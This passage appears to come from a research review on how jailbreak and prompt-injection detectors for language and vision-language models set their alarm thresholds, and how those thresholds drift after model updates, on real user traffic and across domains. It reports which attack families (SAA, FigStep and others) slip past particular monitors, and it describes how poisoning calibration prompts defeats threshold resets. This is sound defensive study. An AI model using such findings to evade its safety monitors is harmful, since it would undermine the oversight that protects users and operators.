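| HiddenDetect | LLaVA | 2% | 0% | 52% | 94% |
| EEG-Defender | Vicuna | 77% | 53% | 69% | 6% |
| PIShield | Qwen2.5 | 100% | 100% | 1% | 21% |

EEG-Defender and PIShield process only the text that accompanies an image. Their false-alarm rates may also be due to reuse of the validation set, which is a simpler explanation than a change in the data. The researchers fitted PIShield's classifier on the validation set and then set its threshold τ on the same inputs, which tends to make τ too low. EEG-Defender's reference points also came from the validation set.

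RCS, which compares an input's distances to benign and malicious examples, flagged 32% of benign texts on Phi-3.5. In one of the three training runs, it flagged 58% of them (347 of 600). Its F1 score on text was still higher than SALLIE's (0.88 against 0.79) because it missed fewer attacks and most of the test inputs were attacks. If one text in a thousand were an attack, about one in nine of SALLIE's flags would be correct, compared with about one in 340 of RCS's.

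The original RCS rule, which chooses τ to maximise a mix of balanced accuracy and F1, did worse on images. It flagged 93% of benign images on Phi-3.5 and 94% on Gemma-3. On SmolVLM2, it raised the average F1 over all inputs from 0.18 to 0.71, but only by flagging most benign inputs. Flagging every input would have scored 0.75.

HiddenDetect, by contrast, flagged no benign images at its image threshold but missed about 94% of attacks, including every FigStep jailbreak. It checks for signs that the model is about to refuse, so it may miss prompt injections because they may contain nothing a model would refuse. That can't explain the FigStep result, since FigStep images contain harmful requests. The threshold was 0.401 for images and 0.305 for text, so using either one for the other input type would have changed both the false-positive rate and the miss rate.

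Refusal signals can also change simply because a request comes with an image. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attached a white canvas to 1,319 harmless and 655 harmful text requests. Across 22 settings of 17 vision-language models, the blank image clearly made refusal more likely in ten settings and less likely in seven. With the image, Qwen3-VL-2B refused 74% of the harmless requests, up from 40%, and one version of LLaVA refused 29% of the harmful requests, down from 62%.

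These refusals come from the models themselves, not from a detector. But Zhang and colleagues found that in three of the five models they examined, the image also changed an internal refusal signal before the first word of the answer. A threshold fitted to such a signal on text alone could therefore be too high or too low once users attach images, depending on the model.

Azov and colleagues asked GPT-4.1-Mini whether each input was an attack, which required no fitted threshold. The model flagged at most 0.2% of benign inputs and had the best overall F1 score, 0.93, but it missed about a quarter of the image attacks. It is slower than a hidden-state detector because it has to generate an answer for every input.

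### When the model is updated

A model can also change while its detector stays the same, for example when an operator installs a new version of the model without refitting anything. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) measured how this affects the threshold, using text-only models with at most 9 billion parameters.

The detector was a probe, a linear classifier that reads one layer of the model. Shire and Kim trained it on harmful and benign prompts and set the threshold τ for 1% false alarms. They then replaced the model with its successor and scored the same prompts with the same probe and threshold. They tested 16 updates, two of them also on a second dataset, for 18 cases in total. In each case they trained five probes and split the benign prompts into calibration and test sets in 1,000 ways.

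The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten cases, fell by at least half in one, and changed by less than a factor of two in seven. The table gives examples.

| Update | False alarms, relative to before | Detection before | Detection after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base to instruct | × 17 | 40% | 79% | 0.917 | 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to instruct | × 6.8 | 41% | 68% | 0.920 | 0.921 |
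| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B | × 3.2 | 42% | 57% | 0.916 | 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to instruct | × 1.6 | 37% | 43% | 0.909 | 0.913 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | × 0.06 | 74% | 37% | 0.978 | 0.973 |

In the first row, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The ratio in the table is larger than 15 because it is the mean of the ratios from the 1,000 splits.) In the last row, the false-alarm rate fell almost to zero and the detector caught half as many harmful prompts. AUROC changed by less than 0.006 in all 18 cases, so neither failure was visible in AUROC.

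The first group of updates mostly turned base models into chat models, while the second mostly updated models that already followed instructions. Eight of the nine cases in the first group at least doubled, compared with two of nine in the second. The groups also differed in how the researchers formatted the prompts, so the kind of update may not explain the difference.

Most of the change in the false-alarm rate came from shifts in the mean and spread of the benign scores. Shire and Kim rescaled the old scores to the new mean and standard deviation and computed the resulting false-alarm rate. In the second group, where they examined several layers per model, this estimate was within a factor of 1.5 of the measured change in 57 of 63 cases. Among the 22 cases where the rate had clearly changed, it was that close in 17, compared with only nine when they adjusted the mean alone.

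Such shifts multiply the false-alarm rate more when the target is stricter. If benign scores are normally distributed and rise by half a standard deviation, a 5% false-alarm rate becomes 12.6%, or 2.5 times the target. A 1% rate becomes 3.4%, and a 0.1% rate, which is SALLIE's limit, becomes nearly 0.5%, almost five times the target. In the study, the false-alarm rate at least doubled in five of the 18 cases with a 5% target and in ten with a 1% target.

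### Resetting the threshold after an update

An operator who has kept the benign calibration prompts can run them through the new model and recompute τ. Shire and Kim did this with 1,000 stored prompts in the nine cases of the first group, and the average false-alarm rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target. This requires no new labels, but it does require the prompts themselves, because their old scores are of no use with the new model.

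Resetting τ doesn't restore the old detection rate. For the Mistral-7B update in the table's first row, detection was 40% before the update, 79% after it with the old τ, and 35% after the reset. The 79% came with the fifteenfold rise in false alarms.

The stored prompts also have to be safe from tampering. With a 1% target and 1,000 prompts, τ is near the tenth-highest score. If an attacker adds ten harmful prompts that score higher than all the benign ones, the new threshold will be above every benign score. In the experiments, detectors whose thresholds were reset on such data caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

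Updates can look safer when studies judge them by AUROC. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, moved probes from four base models to their chat and reasoning successors and found that AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027 on one set of prompts. Tsatsos concluded that the probes can be reused, which is true for ranking prompts, but an operator would still have to check the threshold.

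Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found larger changes in ranking. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases after fine-tuning, but in only 1% to 3% after quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits. Duan then mapped the new model's hidden states back to the old model's, which repaired all 111 cases that needed it, as measured by AUROC. Shire and Kim tried two versions of this remedy while keeping the old threshold. One left the false-alarm rate off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases, and the other in 13. An operator who realigns the hidden states therefore still has to measure false alarms.

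None of these three studies tested a model that processes images. The closest evidence is *Rankings Survive, Scales Drift*, an anonymous 2026 submission that Shire and Kim summarise. It studies probes that predict when a vision-language model will make a mistake. Further training of the model mostly shifted all the probe's scores by a similar amount, which preserved their order but made the probabilities less accurate. A fixed threshold on a jailbreak detector would be vulnerable to the same kind of shift.

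## Thresholds set on curated prompts and applied to real users

Developers usually calibrate a jailbreak detector on curated prompts, which someone wrote or selected for a dataset. Tehabsim and colleagues measured how thresholds set this way perform on prompts from real users. They tested only text-only language models, although one of the detectors, HiddenDetect, was designed for vision-language models.

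No published study seems to have done the same with images, although suitable data exist. *VisionArena* (Chou, Dunlap and colleagues, 2024), for example, contains 230,000 conversations between real users and vision-language models. The closest result is in *PGuard* (2026), whose detectors flagged an average of 0.11% to 0.60% of benign multimodal requests in real traffic, compared with 3.7% to 5.1% of benign text requests. The low multimodal rates could also come from a threshold that is too high.

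Images could make thresholds less reliable, because a detector may learn what the unsafe pictures in one benchmark look like. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple colour statistics separated safe from unsafe examples with an AUROC of at least 0.89 in three of five curated safety benchmarks. Real users' photographs may not follow the same pattern.

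They also set thresholds on one curated benchmark and applied them to another, using linear probes on Qwen3-VL-8B and SmolVLM2. The target false-alarm rate was 5%. The actual rate was 2% to 14% when thresholds set on VSCBench were applied to MSSBench, but 55% to 80% in the opposite direction. Recalibration brought the rate back to about 5%, but the probes then caught only 6% to 14% of unsafe requests, because they ranked unsafe requests above safe ones only slightly more often than chance.

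An operator can also use a vision-language model as the detector by asking it whether an input is unsafe. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) reports that thresholds set to target a 5% false-alarm rate on the training data produced rates from 2.6% to 27.0% on one benchmark, depending on the model.

### The text experiments

Tehabsim and colleagues most closely studied MTK, a detector that Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*. At each layer, MTK ranks 800 benign and 800 malicious reference prompts by how close their hidden states are to the new prompt's, and records the average rank of the ten nearest benign ones. An outlier detector fitted to benign prompts then scores how unusual the resulting sequence of average ranks is.

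The other detectors were GradSafe, HiddenDetect, a linear probe trained on MTK's reference prompts, and windowed perplexity, a simple baseline that measures how improbable stretches of the prompt are under a language model. The researchers tested all five on 7- or 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna.

The attacks came from twelve published families: SAA, nanoGCG, Zulu, AutoDAN, DrAttack, IJP, JailJudge, PAIR, TAP and three versions of PAP. None was adapted to the detectors, so an attacker who tailored attacks to them might evade them more often.

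The researchers set each threshold τ to give a 5% false-alarm rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then applied it to 500 benign prompts from ToxicChat and 500 from WildChat, two collections of messages that real users sent to chatbots.

On curated data, MTK performed about as well as its developers, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, had reported. On Llama-2, it caught 39 of 42 nanoGCG prompts (93%) with a false-alarm rate close to 5% on other Dolly prompts. They had reported 95% detection at the same false-alarm rate.

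### False alarms on real prompts

The table shows the false-alarm rates on ToxicChat with the Dolly thresholds.

| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

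With 200 calibration prompts, a rate would rarely exceed 9% by chance alone, but 16 of the 20 rates did. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 exceeded the 5% target.

The small calibration set isn't the main cause. When Tehabsim and colleagues calibrated MTK on equally small samples of ToxicChat, the false-alarm rate stayed below the rate with the Dolly threshold. Removing WildChat prompts with explicit signs of a jailbreak also made little difference, so a few disguised attacks in the benign data don't explain the result either.

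Dolly prompts score lower than real users' prompts, so a threshold τ set on them is too low for real users. For MTK, one reason may be that 300 of its 800 benign reference prompts also come from Dolly, so new Dolly prompts have close neighbours. The linear probe was trained on the same reference prompts. But windowed perplexity uses no reference prompts and still flagged 12% to 17% of ToxicChat.

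Difficult benign prompts aren't a reliable substitute for real traffic either. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested MTK on OR-Bench, which contains harmless requests with alarming wording. With a threshold set for 5% false alarms on Dolly, MTK flagged only 2% of these requests on Llama-2, compared with 24% of ToxicChat prompts in the later study. A quarter of MTK's benign reference prompts came from OR-Bench, so the test requests, though difficult, were similar to its reference data.

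Thresholds transferred better between ToxicChat and WildChat, though not perfectly. An operator with no traffic yet may therefore do better to set thresholds on another service's real prompts than on a curated collection.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper by Google researchers on detectors intended for production, concludes that changes in the data remain a hard problem for both probes and language models used as classifiers.

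### The cost of recalibration

Tehabsim and colleagues then recalibrated the detectors on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts. This brought MTK's false-alarm rate on other ToxicChat prompts to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but detection rates fell. On Llama-2, MTK's detection rate, averaged over the twelve attack families, fell from 96.5% to 57.0%, and the linear probe's fell from 95.4% to 70.5%. GradSafe's detection rate fell by only 8 percentage points on Llama-2, but on Mistral it fell from 75% to 35%.

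The Dolly threshold achieved its high detection rate by flagging nearly a quarter of real users' benign prompts. If a service received a million requests a day, including 1,000 attacks spread evenly over the twelve families, MTK on Llama-2 would catch 965 attacks and flag about 236,000 benign requests with the Dolly threshold. After recalibration, it would catch 570 attacks and flag about 54,000 benign requests.

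HiddenDetect on Mistral was the exception. Its Dolly threshold had been too high, and recalibration raised its detection rate from 4% to 9%.

The averages hide large differences between attack families. The next table gives MTK's AUROC for some of these families and its detection rate after recalibration to a 5% target.

| Attack family | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
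| SAA | 0.942; 11% | 0.918; 0.2% | 0.981; 100% | 0.850; 3% |
| Zulu | 0.902; 3% | 0.975; 75% | 0.958; 69% | 0.866; 11% |
| AutoDAN | 0.969; 94% | 0.984; 96% | 0.925; 11% | 0.961; 74% |
| DrAttack | 0.922; 58% | 0.960; 86% | 0.928; 12% | 0.957; 79% |
| PAIR | 0.936; 77% | 0.956; 83% | 0.977; 91% | 0.939; 73% |
| Average of all twelve | 0.935; 57% | 0.962; 74% | 0.943; 61% | 0.912; 55% |

On Llama-2, AUROC is almost the same for SAA and PAIR, but MTK detected 11% of SAA prompts and 77% of PAIR prompts. If benign and attack scores were normally distributed with equal spread, the AUROC for SAA would correspond to a detection rate of about 72%.

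Nearly all of SAA's scores on Llama-2 are bunched just below the threshold τ, so lowering τ slightly raised detection of SAA from 11% to 100%. It also raised the false-alarm rate from 5.4% to 7.6%, or 11 more false alarms among the 500 benign test prompts.

An operator would have trouble distinguishing the two settings by their false alarm rates, because with 500 benign prompts each rate has a standard error of about one percentage point.

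MTK did badly on the original SAA prompts, which all contain the same harmful request, and also on a version with 850 different requests, where it caught 11% on Llama-2, 0.7% on Llama-3 and 2% on Vicuna. The repeated request might explain why the original prompts' scores are so close together.

### A 1% target

Because a 5% false-alarm rate is too high for many services, Tehabsim and colleagues also set thresholds for a 1% rate on real prompts. The table gives the detection rates, averaged over the twelve families.

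| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 12.5% | 17.4% | 16.0% | 36.9% |
| Linear probe | 36.3% | 41.6% | 28.6% | 18.8% |
| GradSafe | 22.0% | 20.0% | 17.8% | 21.3% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.9% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 26.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 17.1% | 16.0% | 12.3% | 8.5% |

No detector that reads the model's internal states caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average. MTK had the highest average AUROC, 0.962 on Llama-3, but caught only 17.4% of attacks there. On Mistral, lowering the target false-positive rate from 5% to 1% reduced MTK's detection of SAA from 100% to 0.2%.

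The figures aren't a fair ranking of the detectors, because the researchers had to adapt HiddenDetect to text-only models and GradSafe to every model except Llama-2. The figures also measure how many attack prompts a detector flags, not how much harm it prevents, and some of those prompts would have failed anyway.

Some misses have nothing to do with the threshold. HiddenDetect's AUROC for SAA on Llama-3 was 0.09, far below chance.

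Windowed perplexity performed poorly on average but caught every SAA prompt on three of the models at the 1% target. An operator could combine it with another detector by giving each a 0.5% target. Together they would flag at most 1% of benign prompts if both met their targets, but each would catch fewer attacks than it would at 1%.

### Changing the reference prompts

MTK's detection rates also depend on which prompts it uses as references. When Tehabsim and colleagues drew new sets of reference prompts but kept the test prompts and the outlier detector's random settings the same, detection of SAA on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100%.

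The random seeds in the published version of MTK determine its reference prompts, among other things. Compared with about 50 alternatives, these seeds gave the highest average AUROC on three models and the second highest on Llama-2. On Mistral, MTK detected every SAA prompt with the published seed, but the median detection rate across seeds was 30%.

The researchers also tested whether replacing 200 of the 800 malicious references with SAA-like prompts that were not in the test set would improve detection of SAA. As a control, they replaced the same references with ordinary malicious prompts. They refitted the outlier detector and reset the threshold τ each time. The table gives the detection rate for SAA, followed by the average for the other eleven families.

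| Reference prompts | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4%; 61% | 0.2%; 79% | 44%; 47% | 1%; 56% |
| Ordinary replacements | 0%; 56% | 0.2%; 79% | 36%; 42% | 1%; 56% |
| SAA-like replacements | 71%; 56% | 100%; 73% | 32%; 10% | 100%; 49% |

On Llama-3 and Vicuna, the SAA-like references raised detection of SAA to 100% but lowered average detection of the other families by 6 to 7 percentage points. On Llama-2, detection of SAA rose a lot, and detection of the other families fell no more than it did with ordinary replacements. On Mistral, detection of SAA fell, and detection of the other families dropped nearly to zero.

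MTK's ranking rule helps explain the gains. At each layer, the average rank of the k nearest benign references is

r = (k + 1)/2 + (1/k) Σⱼ mⱼ

where mⱼ is the number of malicious references closer to the prompt than its j-th nearest benign reference. With k = 10, the lowest possible value is 5.5, when the ten nearest references are all benign. On Llama-2, Llama-3 and Vicuna, SAA prompts had fewer malicious references ahead of the benign ones than ordinary benign prompts did, so by this measure they looked especially harmless. Adding SAA-like references gives them malicious neighbours. If 40 of these were closer than any benign reference, r would rise to 45.5.

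On Mistral, SAA prompts already had more malicious references ahead of them than benign prompts did. The new references may have made benign prompts' ranks more varied, which would make attacks stand out less.

Even a few faulty reference prompts can change a detector's AUROC. The Llama-2 set contained three prompts with formatting errors, which often ranked close to SAA prompts. Across 50 random seeds, MTK's AUROC for SAA tended to be higher when the reference set contained more of these faulty prompts. Replacing them with ordinary malicious prompts lowered the AUROC.

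Adding benign examples can also make a detector miss more attacks. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues added OR-Bench prompts, labelled benign, to the training data of several other detectors. For one of these, SaP, false alarms on OR-Bench fell from 3% to 1%, but detection of jailbreaks fell from 73% to 41%.

### Moving between regulatory domains

Thresholds can also fail when they are set on one curated dataset and applied to a similar one. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta et al., 2026) studies detectors that check whether a described case breaks a written rule, such as a limit on how long a company may keep personal data. The cases come from 20 domains, including data protection, healthcare privacy and finance.

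Their own detector, like NEARSIDE, scores an input along the direction between the average hidden states of two groups, in this case compliant cases and violations. They fitted this direction and a 5% threshold in each of 20 domains, then applied both to each of the other 19, giving 380 ordered pairs.

| | Same domain | Another domain |
|---|---|---|
| Average AUROC | 0.952 | 0.943 |
| False-alarm rate, 5% target | 5% | Median 7%; 26–31% at the 95th percentile |
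| Average accuracy, threshold midway between the groups | 90% | 88% |

The direction carried over well, with an AUROC of at least 0.79 for every pair. The median false-alarm rate was also fairly close to the target, but in one in twenty pairs the rate was more than five times the target, which the average accuracy hardly reflects.

Some of the spread is due to sampling error, since the smallest domain had only 16 pairs of test cases. Sadhu and colleagues therefore also looked at 210 domain pairs less affected by small samples.

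The direction probably carries over because it doesn't depend on the rule. Deleting the rule from every case and refitting the detector raised its average AUROC slightly, to 0.955. The detector seems to respond to a general impression of wrongdoing that the domains share. A direction fitted on compliance data was near chance on general safety data, and vice versa, so that impression doesn't extend to every kind of harm.

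The original thresholds worked less well for published guard models, such as WildGuard, which caught only 8% to 22% of regulatory violations. Setting new thresholds with ten labelled pairs from the target domain raised WildGuard's F1 score from 0.12 to 0.72 and Qwen3Guard's from 0.16 to 0.80. Llama Guard 3's rose from 0.27 to 0.58, but flagging every case would have scored 0.67 because half the cases were violations.
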